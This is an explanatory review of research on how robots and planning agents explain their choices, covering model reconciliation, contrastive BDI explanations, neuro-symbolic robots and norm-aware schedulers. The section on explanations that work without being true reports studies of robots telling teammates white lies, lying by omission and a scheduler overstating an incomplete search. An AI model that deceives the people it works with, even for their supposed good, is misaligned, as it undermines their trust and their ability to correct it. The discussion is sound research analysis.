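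A more detailed question can also get a more detailed answer. In one demonstration, a Fetch robot puts away groceries but leaves a jar of sugar for a person to place on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself, and the answer is that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom and learns that the gripper would hit the table. The demonstration did not test whether users understood the answers.

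The same approach can explain why a task has no solution. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes a tool for chatbot designers that looks for the smallest set of facts that still makes a problem unsolvable.

The nurse's suggestion of the east corridor, by contrast, would work and is only slightly slower. The lattice method refutes foils by showing that they fail, so it can't refute one that works but is less efficient. The book gives a broader definition that covers this case, in which the explanation must update the person's model so that the robot's plan is at least as efficient as each foil.

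### How the robot could learn what the person believes

Chakraborti and colleagues' original method needs the person's whole model, written in the same planning language as the robot's. They say that a robot would have to learn this model, but they assume it is available so that they can concentrate on the explanations. In practice, obtaining the model is the main obstacle. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call the assumption unrealistic for robots that help disabled people at home, since users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. When one worker hands a task over to another, the robot may not even know whose beliefs to estimate. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) therefore reconciles different records of the task's state instead of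 using the recipient's model.

A robot can try to learn which explanations work without modelling beliefs in detail. In one method from the book, people mark which steps of a plan make sense to them after receiving various messages about the robot. A program learns to predict these judgements, then looks for the set of messages that should make every step acceptable with the least communication. The predictions will be useful only if later users think like the people who supplied the data.

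Another option is to prepare one explanation that works for every model the person might have. In a rescue example, the robot is unsure about four points, such as whether the commander knows that the robot can't use its hands, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The robot only has to check two models that it constructs, one in which the task is as easy as any of the 16 allow and one in which it is as hard as any of them allow. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all 16, and if no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in any of them. The robot searches for changes to the person's model that satisfy both conditions.

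The resulting explanation may contain things the commander already knows. When the robot can estimate how likely each model is, it can instead accept an explanation that works for models that together account for most of the probability. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the approach to uncertain beliefs of this kind.

Asking the commander what she knows is often simpler. The rescue robot might ask whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan may already be optimal in every model of the task she could still have, in which case it can stop explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that stopping there can amount to lying by omission, since the robot may be relying on her other mistakes to keep the explanation short.

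Besch and colleagues' robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair, infers the user's relevant belief from their question. If someone asks why it can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model matches the words to the robot's records. The program checks whether the robot knows about such objects, whether the action is actually possible, whether the robot has detected a green cup nearby, and whether some precondition is missing. It reports the first mismatch it finds. The robot therefore doesn't need a full model of the user, but it reveals a difference only when the user encounters it and asks.

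The user can also correct the robot. If it won't put something in the microwave because its model lists the door as closed, she can reply that the door is open, and the program updates the model. The original method always moves the person's model towards the robot's, even when the robot is wrong. A decision-support system for firefighting described in the book allows similar corrections. When it explains that the fire chief must be alerted before the commander sends either rescuers or big engines, the commander can accept the rule for rescuers and reject the one for engines, and the system makes a new plan.

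### Explanations that work without being true

A program that looks for any change to the supervisor's model that makes its plan acceptable could easily choose a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by allowing only changes that agree with the robot's model. Without this restriction, they note, the planner could deceive people, which raises serious ethical concerns, though they also consider white lies an interesting research problem. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

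In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people about such lies. In their scenario, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A truthful explanation has to list all the blockages, but the rescuer could satisfy a puzzled teammate by claiming that a single door is blocked. Some participants imagined telling this lie to a human, others judged a robot that told it to a human, and the rest imagined telling it to a robot.

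Opinions on this and other kinds of deception were sharply divided. About 60% approved of the white lie when the teammate was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, support disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. None of the three groups had to imagine being deceived, so the survey provides little evidence about whether a commander would accept it. The lie could also do harm beyond the conversation, for instance if the commander sent another team the long way round to avoid a door that was actually clear.

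Another way to keep the explanation short was more popular. The rescuer could say that the left and right parts of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map, which is true but played no part in the planning. Only 15% objected when one human said this to another, and support was higher when a robot was involved.

The paper ends with a personal note from one of its authors, who had developed the underlying algorithms as a student and felt obliged to consider how others might misuse them. Sreedharan and colleagues' book adds practical objections to lying. A robot that is allowed to invent facts has far more possible changes to search through than one that must stick to its own model, so telling the truth may be easier to compute. If the robot lies for the good of the team but its information turns out to be wrong, its teammates may judge it much more harshly than they would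 for an honest mistake.

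## An agent that answers from its goals, beliefs and preferences

Replanning and model reconciliation need a planner that can search for new plans. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent instead chooses among plans a programmer wrote in advance. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, the agent responds to an event, such as a new goal, by retrieving every plan written for it, as Davies and Esfandiari explain in *Ex-Plan*. It then drops the plans whose conditions don't match its beliefs, commits to one of the rest and carries out its steps.

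A program can explain an agent's action by looking up which options the agent had and which conditions held at the time. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier program of this kind to answer contrastive questions such as "why did you do X instead of F?" The answers use three kinds of reason that Bertram Malle found in people's explanations of their own behaviour: desires, beliefs and "valuings", which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. In Winikoff's program, a valuing is a preference for one option over another.

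### Six reasons for getting a staff card

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues introduced the example of an academic who wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and its machine works only with a staff card. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, also free. The shop sells the best coffee.

A goal-plan tree sets out these options, with the main goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches:

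```
get coffee (choose one)
├─ get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
│   ├─ get a staff card (choose one)
│   │   ├─ get own card, if the agent has one
│   │   └─ get a colleague's card, if the colleague is available
│   ├─ go to the kitchen
│   └─ get coffee from the machine
├─ get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
│   ├─ go to the office
│   ├─ get a coffee pod
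│   └─ get coffee from Ann's machine
└─ get shop coffee, if the agent has money (in order)
    ├─ go to the shop
    ├─ pay
    └─ get coffee from the shop
```

Suppose the agent has money and its own card, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the program collects six reasons. If the person adds "instead of a colleague's", only two of those reasons remain.

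| Reason | Kind | Why the full answer includes it | Still there with the foil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | desire | this is the goal that the card served | no |
| It had its own card | belief | the action required this | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | the kitchen plan required this | no |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | this ruled out office coffee | no |
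| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | preference | both cards were available | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | preference | both were available | no |

The full answer omits the goal of getting coffee, because "it wanted kitchen coffee" already implies it.

The beliefs and goals in this answer are the ones the agent used to select its plan, so they are faithful as long as the tree matches the agent's program. The preferences are less reliable because Winikoff's rule infers them from the choice itself. If the agent passed over an available option, the explanation reports that it preferred the one it took. An agent that picked at random would get the same explanation. In the original story, the visitor cares most about the quality of the coffee and would not have chosen the kitchen if they had money to spend. For that story, Winikoff and colleagues attached a quality,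 a cost and a distance to each option, so the program could also explain what made one option better than another. Winikoff notes that the new method could use the same information.

Some agents take the first available option in a fixed order instead of weighing their options. Winikoff's trees have a separate label for such choices, so explanations of them don't mention preferences. If a designer uses the wrong label for such a choice, the explanations will mention preferences the agent never had.

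### What the foil filters out

Winikoff uses a contrastive question to filter the full answer, removing whatever the fact and foil share. For example, getting one's own card and getting a colleague's card both serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the answer omits that goal and everything else the two actions share higher in the tree.

To put this in symbols, let A(X) be the set of goals above action X in the tree, and let c be the lowest goal that is above both X and F. The program takes desires, and the conditions that made the plan possible, only from

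A(X) \ A(F),

which is the set of goals above X that are not also above F. It always keeps the conditions of X itself. For preferences and for options that were ruled out, it also looks at c, where the paths to the two actions separate:

(A(X) \ A(F)) ∪ {c}.

In the example, every goal above one card is also above the other, so the first set is empty. The goal c is "get a staff card", and the preference for the agent's own card comes from this goal.

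The filter also removes the conditions of any earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing they didn't expect.

How much this shortens the answer depends on where the foil is in the tree. If the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top, and the rule returns all six reasons. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for one card over another, don't explain why the agent didn't go to the shop. They stay in the answer because the filter doesn't check whether each remaining reason counts against this foil.

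When the person doesn't state a foil, the program combines the answers for every valid one:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for all f in vf(X).

Here E(X/f) is the set of reasons for doing X instead of f, and vf(X) is the set of valid foils. A valid foil is an action that could have come first if the agent had chosen differently at some point above X, provided that X could also have come first on its own branch. For getting one's own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The combined answer again contains all six reasons, so in this case the filter doesn't shorten the answer to a plain "why?".

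The definition also gives no valid foils for going to the kitchen, because that action comes after getting a card and so can't be the first on its branch. A plain "Why did you go to the kitchen?" would therefore produce an empty answer, though the formula works if the person names the shop as the foil.

### Finding the moment when the foil became impossible

Davies and Esfandiari's method gives a more specific answer by searching the agent's log. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The program finds the plan behind the order, πᴿ, and a plan that would have fetched the beer, πꟳ. It then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires:

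Δ = Pre(πꟳ) \ Pre(πᴿ).

The only such condition is that there is beer in the fridge. The program looks back through the log for the last event that made this condition false, which was when the robot reached the fridge and found no beer. An engineer could then check whether the fridge was empty at that moment or whether the robot had failed to see a bottle.

This approach works better for the beer example than for the staff card example. No event had made it impossible to use the colleague's card, so the explanation has to come from a preference.

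### How the answers grow in larger trees

Winikoff measured the effect of the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches per goal. For each action and each of its valid foils, a program compared the sizes of the full and contrastive answers. When the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the median size of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer grew. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for the trees of a lift controller and a logistics program, both from a competition for BDI agents.

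The medians don't rule out long answers when the foil is far away in the tree, as with the shop. The results also don't show how much the method would shorten the answer to a plain "why?", because every question in the test named a foil.

Shorter explanations are not always better. In an earlier survey, described in *Why Bad Coffee?*, 109 people ranked five explanations of the visitor's choice. The most popular either combined preferences with beliefs or compared the options concretely, for example by saying that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence that single-factor explanations were too short.

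### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff tested the contrastive answers in an online survey about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that assists rescue workers. Participants read three short scenarios about each. One group received full explanations of what the machine did, another received contrastive ones, and the third received none. Software produced the reasons, and a person put them into English.

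Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 respondents for failing at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 for giving inconsistent answers to different questions about trust. This left 104 people, or about 35 per group. Trust was also the main outcome, so the second exclusion could have affected the result if it removed different sorts of people from each group.

After the third scenario for each machine, participants answered questions about how much they trusted it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median score for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042).

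Other measures gave less support to the contrastive explanations. In two of the six scenarios, people who read them were more confident that the machine had done the right thing, and in one scenario they felt they understood its decision better. That one result for understanding (p = 0.041) could easily be chance, because each measure was compared in six scenarios. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or whether the level of detail was about right.

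At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them.

| What the machine did | Reasons in the full answer | Contrastive answer | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | all the ingredients were at home | contrastive |
| Robot mixed them by hand | 3 | it had no mixer | contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 | it had a spatula | full |
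| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | 4 | it was not at the charging station | full |
| Drone gave supplies to a rescue worker | 7 | it was with the worker and had supplies still to deliver | no clear preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | 7 | it had no supplies and was not at the depot | no clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that people disliked a contrastive answer when they would not have thought of its foil. In the answer about the spatula, the assumed foil is tossing the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that fact.

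The same explanation fits the drone with the low battery. Its contrastive answer explained why it flew to the charging station instead of charging on the spot. But the drone had just agreed to guide a rescue worker, so people may have wondered why it wasn't doing that. The reason was its low battery, which appeared only in the full answer.

None of the answers in the study, full or contrastive, mentioned a preference, although people had valued preferences in the earlier surveys. The study therefore tested only part of what the method can produce.

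### When no explanation does just as well

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, the spatula and the low battery, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The contrastive group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Winikoff concludes that full explanations reduced trust, but the significant drop was in confidence that the action was correct. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the full-explanation group's median trust, so its statistical tests are a better guide here than its medians.

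The higher trust among people who read contrastive answers may therefore come from a problem with the full answers, which Winikoff suspects were too long or complex. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the two full answers that reduced confidence had only four reasons each, while those with seven reasons didn't reduce it.

Some of the full answers also contained confusing details. In the last two drone scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but the full answer gave its task as guiding a rescue worker. In the low-battery scenario, the full answer stated that the drone had received no new requests, just after participants had read that it had accepted one. The contrastive answers left these statements out, which may explain part of their advantage, at least for the drone.

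Another possible reason is that the full answer was redundant. Participants had already read that the pancake's first side was ready and that the robot had a spatula, so the answer added little except that the robot wanted to make pancakes. Fox and colleagues had warned planners against stating the obvious.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can discourage people outside surveys too. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) followed children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes who used a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot suggested tasks, such as watching a video about diabetes. It sometimes explained its behaviour through beliefs and goals, sometimes through emotions, and sometimes not at all. The children followed its suggestions more often when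 it gave no explanation. Winikoff reports that Kaptein and colleagues thought the robot may have been telling the children things they already knew.

Kaptein and colleagues did not test contrastive explanations, and following a suggestion is different from trusting it. A child who learns the reason for a quiz may reasonably decide to skip it. But their experiment lasted much longer than Winikoff's survey and measured what people did rather than what they thought of a written scenario.

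### Trust that a machine deserves

Winikoff presents the higher trust as a benefit because the robot and drone in the scenarios never made a mistake, so more trust was always appropriate. The survey therefore can't show whether contrastive answers would also help people notice when a machine is wrong.

They might do the opposite. Suppose the drone's battery was full but a faulty sensor had reported it as low. "I was not at the charging station" would be a true and short answer to the contrastive question, but the full answer would also mention the low battery, giving an operator a chance to spot the fault. A fairer test would mix correct and faulty behaviour and check whether trust rises when the behaviour is correct and falls when it is faulty.

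A driving experiment came closer to this by including collisions. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, showed 101 people 24 sequences of drawings and asked them to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car. Each of four groups saw a different kind of caption. "Why" captions gave the reason for an action, "why not" captions explained why the car hadn't done something else, "what if" captions described what another action would lead to, and "what" captions described only the car's action.

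Trust did not improve significantly in any group, and most ratings fell slightly. People who understood the car better did not come to trust it more either (the correlation was 0.037). This may have been sensible, since they had seen the car fail to avoid collisions in which other drivers broke the rules. One participant said that a self-driving car should avoid collisions more often than this one did.

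### Deciding who was responsible

Omeiza's clearest result concerned responsibility. In a 30-question quiz, ten questions were about which road users had or had not broken the rules. The "why not" group did significantly better on these than each of the other groups, including the "why" group (p = 0.007). In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations in particular can make self-driving cars more accountable.

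However, the captions differed in emphasis as well as form. For near misses and collisions, the template for "why not" captions required an emphatic statement of the road rule or the meaning of the sign. The "why" captions mentioned the offence and the rule it broke, but without this emphasis. Traffic in the drawings also kept to the right and followed some invented signs, to put the British participants on an equal footing. Under these conditions, a clear statement of the rules would help anyone identify who had broken them, with or without a foil. A better comparison would state the rule in the same words for both groups.

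The "why not" group also had the highest average score on the whole quiz, 20.2 out of 30, compared with 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". Its lead over the "what" and "what if" groups was significant, but Omeiza does not report a significant lead over "why". Participants still rated the "why" captions as better explanations, giving them an average of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for "why not".

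### Explanations that help but that people don't like

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) found a larger gap between what people liked and what helped them. They trained neural networks to drive a simulated car on a motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of these each agent valued more.

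One explanation was a video that compared what the agent did with what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual. Another was a bar chart that split the agent's expected reward into its three sources. A third combined the two.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected driving scenes only | 31% | – |
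| Comparison video | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, where everyone saw all three explanations, 57% ranked the comparison video first, although people who used it gave the fewest correct answers. The combination worked best, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations.

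Winikoff cites the study by Amitai and colleagues as another case where what people prefer differs from what is effective. However, people in Winikoff's survey trusted the machine more when its answers were shorter, whereas Amitai and colleagues' participants understood the agent best when they had the most information. The results may differ because Winikoff measured trust, which is an opinion about the machine, while Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could correctly identify what an agent valued.

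The combined explanation was also more contrastive than its parts. Its bar chart showed the expected rewards for both the chosen action and the alternative, so people could see where the car would go and what the agent would lose by choosing differently. A comparison of outcomes may need reasons to be useful. Users of Krarup and colleagues' warehouse planner had complained that reasons were missing when they saw two plans side by side.

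In both studies, a program or a researcher picked the foil. Amitai and colleagues assumed that people would find the agent's second-best action the most informative foil, and they suggest letting users choose the foil in future. Winikoff also recommends letting people name it.

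## A robot that reasons in logic and sees with neural networks

The agent that wanted coffee could cite Ann's absence as a reason, but its answer didn't explain why it believed she was absent. When a robot gets its beliefs from a camera, people may want that explanation too. *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a robot that can provide it. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, rearranges blocks, cups and other objects on a table. It plans with logical rules and uses a neural network when the rules can't determine what an image shows.

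### Rules with exceptions

Suppose a robot has to fetch a book and knows only that books are usually in the library. It concludes that this one is there. If it then learns that the book is a cookbook, and that cookbooks are in the kitchen, it has to withdraw its conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when someone adds more. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if new information can cancel earlier conclusions. The book example comes from Sridharan and Meadows's *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, which describes earlier work on the same architecture.

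Sridharan writes the robot's knowledge in a version of Answer Set Prolog, a programming language for non-monotonic reasoning. The language has two kinds of "not". The statement ¬a means the robot believes a is false, while "not a" means only that the robot doesn't believe a is true, so a statement can be true, false or unknown. A default such as "books are usually in the library" holds unless there is evidence against it. If a book turns up elsewhere, a special rule lets the robot drop the default for that book, which removes the contradiction.

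Other rules give the effects and preconditions of actions. For example, putting one block on another causes the first to be on the second, and the robot can't pick up an object that is below another. A program called a solver then looks for an answer set, which is a collection of statements that fits all the rules and observations. The answer set represents what the robot believes at each step and contains the plan.

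### What the rules can't settle

Before moving anything, the robot has to judge which objects in an image are partly hidden and which stacks are stable. It tries the rules first. If they give no answer, or contradict the label on a training image, the robot picks out the relevant parts of the image and uses them to train a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for analysing images. The network then provides the judgement.

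The robot also learns new rules from these images. A program builds a decision tree, a series of questions about features such as size and surface that separates, say, stable objects from unstable ones. Branches supported by enough examples become candidate rules, and the robot keeps the combination that classifies ten labelled scenes most accurately. One rule it learned was that an object on top of something with an irregular surface is unstable. Rules that the robot neither uses nor relearns lose strength over time, and it eventually removes them.

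The robot can also learn new rules from unexpected results. In one example, it failed to pick up a heavy cup because its arm was too light, so it added a rule that a light arm can't lift a heavy cup.

Learned rules give the robot more to cite in its explanations, but they summarise the images that the neural network handles without describing the network's calculations. If the network labels a stack unstable and the robot then cites the rule about irregular surfaces, the explanation is post hoc. It can be faithful only if the robot uses that rule to make the judgement.

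### Three questions about a stack of blocks

In one of Sridharan's examples, a blue block sits on an orange block, and the robot has to put the orange block on the table. It picks up the blue block at step 0, puts it on the table at step 1, and picks up the orange block at step 2.

Someone asks why it picked up the blue block. The program looks at the later actions and searches for rules that could have prevented them. It finds this one:

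```
¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(obj_relation(below, A, B), I)
```

The robot can't pick up block A at step I if A is below block B at that step. The program substitutes actual blocks for A and B and checks the answer set. The orange block was below the blue one at step 0 but not at step 1, so picking up the blue block removed an obstacle. The robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

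The person then asks why the robot didn't put the blue block on a tennis ball. The program searches for rules that forbid this action and finds that the robot can't put an object on an irregular surface. It confirms that the ball's surface is irregular and gives that as the reason.

For a question about a belief, the program finds a rule that leads to the belief, checks that the rule's conditions are in the answer set, and then does the same for each condition until no more rules apply. If someone asks why the robot believes that object 1 is unstable, the result might be this small proof tree:

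```
object 1 is unstable
└─ object 1 has a small base
    ├─ object 2 is below object 1
    ├─ object 2 is small
    └─ object 1 is big
```

The robot's answer contains the three facts at the bottom. It leaves out the rules that connect them to the conclusion, so the listener has to know that a big object on a small one tends to fall.

An intervention test can check predictions from these answers. If someone takes the blue block away beforehand, the robot should go straight for the orange one. But when several branches of a proof tree support the same conclusion, the program chooses one of the shortest, so if an object is both small and irregular, the robot may give only its irregular surface as the reason for not stacking a big block on it. If someone then replaces that object with a small, flat one, the robot still won't stack the big block on it.

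The procedure for why-not questions also covers only forbidden actions. If the robot could have put the blue block somewhere else by taking two extra steps, no rule forbids that, so the program can't give a rule as the reason. Krarup and colleagues' replanning is more useful here because it can show that the alternative takes longer.

The proof tree shows that a belief follows from the rules, but the program builds it after the solver finishes, so it doesn't record the solver's search. The s(CASP) system instead starts from the question and works back through the rules to the facts that support an answer. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) recommends this method partly because its steps are easy to turn into explanations, and mentions a system that uses it to plan household tasks in a simulated home.

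Sometimes the robot has to ask a clarifying question before it can answer. Mota and Sridharan, in *Answer me this*, give the example "Why did you pick up the yellow object?" when the robot has moved both a yellow cylinder and a yellow block. The robot looks for a feature that narrows down the candidates, prefers questions that mention few features, and then ranks the features by how much people like to use them and how easily it can detect them. In an illustrative calculation, colour scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 and shape only 0.36. But colour can't distinguish two yellow objects, so the robot asks whether the person means the cylinder or the block. The reply identifies the action in question but not the foil, which can matter just as much, as Miller's example of the opened door showed.

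### Scores for the answers

Sridharan tested the explanations on 40 arrangements of real objects and 40 simulated ones. The robot made plans for five goals in each arrangement and answered four questions about each plan, 1,600 questions in all. Its program lacked some rules at the start, and Sridharan compared the robot's answers with and without the rules it had learned to fill the gaps.

The scores measure how well the facts in each answer match the facts the designer expected. Precision is the share of the robot's facts that were expected, and recall is the share of the expected facts that the robot included. Each cell gives the score without the learned rules, then with them.

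| Question | Precision, real scenes | Recall, real scenes | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 78.5% → 100% | 67.5% → 100% | 70.8% → 100% | 58% → 100% |
| Why this action? | 76.3% → 95.3% | 66.8% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 93.0% | 57% → 93.0% |
| Why not that action? | 96.6% → 96.6% | 64% → 100% | 90.5% → 96.4% | 65.2% → 100% |
| Why this belief? | 96.7% → 99% | 95.6% → 100% | 92.7% → 98.4% | 90.3% → 99.2% |

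Sridharan attributes the remaining errors to unnecessary facts in the answers, but a recall of 93% means some answers also left out necessary facts.

Without the learned rules, the robot scored low on describing its plans, which is odd because it only has to list its own actions. This is probably because its plans were often wrong. In real scenes, 49% of its plans were incorrect without the learned rules, and none were with them. If the expected answers described correct plans, a robot that accurately described a bad plan would have lost marks. The scores would then measure whether the robot had the right rules as well as whether it reported its reasons faithfully.

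In a separate test, Sridharan removed five rules and ran the learning program 20 times. The learned rules had 96% precision and 95% recall when a rule with an irrelevant extra condition counted as correct, but 69% and 78% when it didn't. An irrelevant condition can easily end up in an explanation as if it were a reason. Sridharan left studies with people for later, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the answers useful.

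### The argument for a shared vocabulary

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that any AI system that works with people needs to communicate in symbols those people already understand, however it works internally. They leave open whether it should also reason in symbols.

The alternative is to exchange raw data such as pictures, videos and recorded movements. Kambhampati and colleagues think this demands too much effort from people once a task involves many steps. The hospital robot could show the nurse a video of itself fetching the card from reception, but she would still have to work out that the east corridor has a locked door. Words like "door" and "card" also let her give the robot instructions, such as never to use the corridor at night. This is much easier than comparing pairs of videos until a program can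 infer her preferences.

A symbolic model has advantages besides its vocabulary. A program can use it to simulate a foil, as in replanning, and people can check a proof one step at a time. For example, someone who doubts that the tennis ball has an irregular surface can pick it up and look.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a social robot's explanations must accurately describe what caused its action, what the action was for, and which norms the robot took into account. A symbolic interface alone doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a plausible account from a separate program. If a robot drops a cup, it may have lost its grip, or it may have wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. These failures look the same to an observer but need different repairs, so the explanation has to come from what the robot was actually trying to do.

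Researchers disagree about what symbols are for. Kambhampati and colleagues accept a symbolic approximation of a non-symbolic system, provided the system tracks how uncertain the approximation is. Arnold and colleagues consider after-the-fact rationalisations highly problematic for robots that share spaces with people.

### Fitting symbols to a system that doesn't use them

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) tried the approximate approach on video games in *Bridging the Gap*. Their system needs only a simulator in which to try out actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to reach a key without touching a skull that moves along the floor. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and a user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The simulator shows that walking left fails. To explain why, the system uses concepts supplied by people, such as "skull on the left". Each concept has a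 classifier, a small program that learns from examples to detect whether the concept applies.

The system starts with a set H of all the concepts that are absent at the moment of failure. Negated concepts count too, so H includes "no skull on the left". It then samples nearby situations s in which walking left does work, and each time keeps only the concepts that are present:

H ← H ∩ C(s)

Here C(s) is the set of concepts that apply in situation s. "No skull on the left" stays in H because it holds whenever the move succeeds, and the system reports it as the missing precondition. If H becomes empty, the vocabulary lacks the concept needed for the explanation.

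The system uses a similar search for foils that work but cost too much. In a modified version of the game, the agent can attack the skull. The system finds that an attack costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the full method calculates a probability for each candidate instead of discarding a candidate at the first mismatch. Sreedharan and colleagues found the right explanation in every test on this game and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one case the system's confidence was only about 0.51, because the concept was so common that finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence.

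They also had 48 students play a version of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box. When players broke this rule, 23 received the missing precondition and 25 saw a saliency map highlighting the area around the switch. The first group finished in an average of 44 seconds and the second in 134 (p = 0.021). This supports Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that symbols save effort. But the students were learning the rules of a game, and the experiment didn't test whether they understood an agent's decisions.

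The explanations are only justifications in Miller's sense, so they wouldn't satisfy Arnold and colleagues. The agent might jump at that spot simply because jumping there earned rewards during training.

Such an explanation can also name the wrong cause. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations made from users' own concepts could easily feed their confirmation bias. Suppose wet-floor stands appear in the hospital only when the floor is wet. The search would then rule out neither "no stand" nor "dry floor", and a nurse who already blames the stands would take this as confirmation. Somebody would have to put a stand on a dry floor to tell the two apart.

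### Norms as reasons

People sometimes ask whether a robot was allowed to do what it did. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. After a fight broke out nearby, a bystander tried to call the police by pressing the robot's buttons, but the buttons didn't work for that, and the robot continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it could at least have explained its job and that only an authorised official could change its route.

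In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues built an agent that follows its norms as far as it can. To answer a why-question, it compares how far its actions and the alternatives would break those norms. In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), users can add a norm by saying "you must", or ask a counterfactual question about the norms rather than the world by telling the agent to suppose that one of them no longer applies.

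*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the idea to scheduling nurses. Its program is also written in Answer Set Programming and has 20 policies, which are rules it may break for a penalty. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 penalty points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 plus one for each missing nurse. The solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total.

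A user might ask why Zelda had 3 February 2024 off. The program forbids that day off, makes a new schedule and lists the policies that the new schedule breaks. One of them is Zelda's preference for her days off to start on a Saturday, which 3 February was. The explanation is faithful to the model because it uses the same policies and penalties that were used to make the original schedule.

A question about another nurse, Howard, shows how such an explanation can go wrong. The user asks why he wasn't on the day shift on 8 February. To answer, the program looks for a schedule in which he must work that shift, but this time the solver can't finish its search. After five seconds without a new schedule, the program stops the solver and uses the latest one, in which a nurse called Yanni works a night although she prefers days. The program then answers that "all possible schedules would violate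 policies" if Howard worked that shift, although the search was incomplete, and adds a note that other schedules may break different policies.

The interrupted search doesn't prove this. There might be a schedule in which Howard works the day shift and nobody loses anything, which would make the solver's original choice arbitrary. When Krarup and colleagues' planner likewise ran out of time, it reported only that it had found no plan. An accurate answer for Howard would have been "The best schedule found so far would put Yanni on a night shift."

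Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear on first reading, and five wanted more information about Howard's schedule. Participants were asked whether the explanations were clear, not whether they were true, and nobody could have spotted the unsupported claim from the text alone.

### Who supplies the symbols

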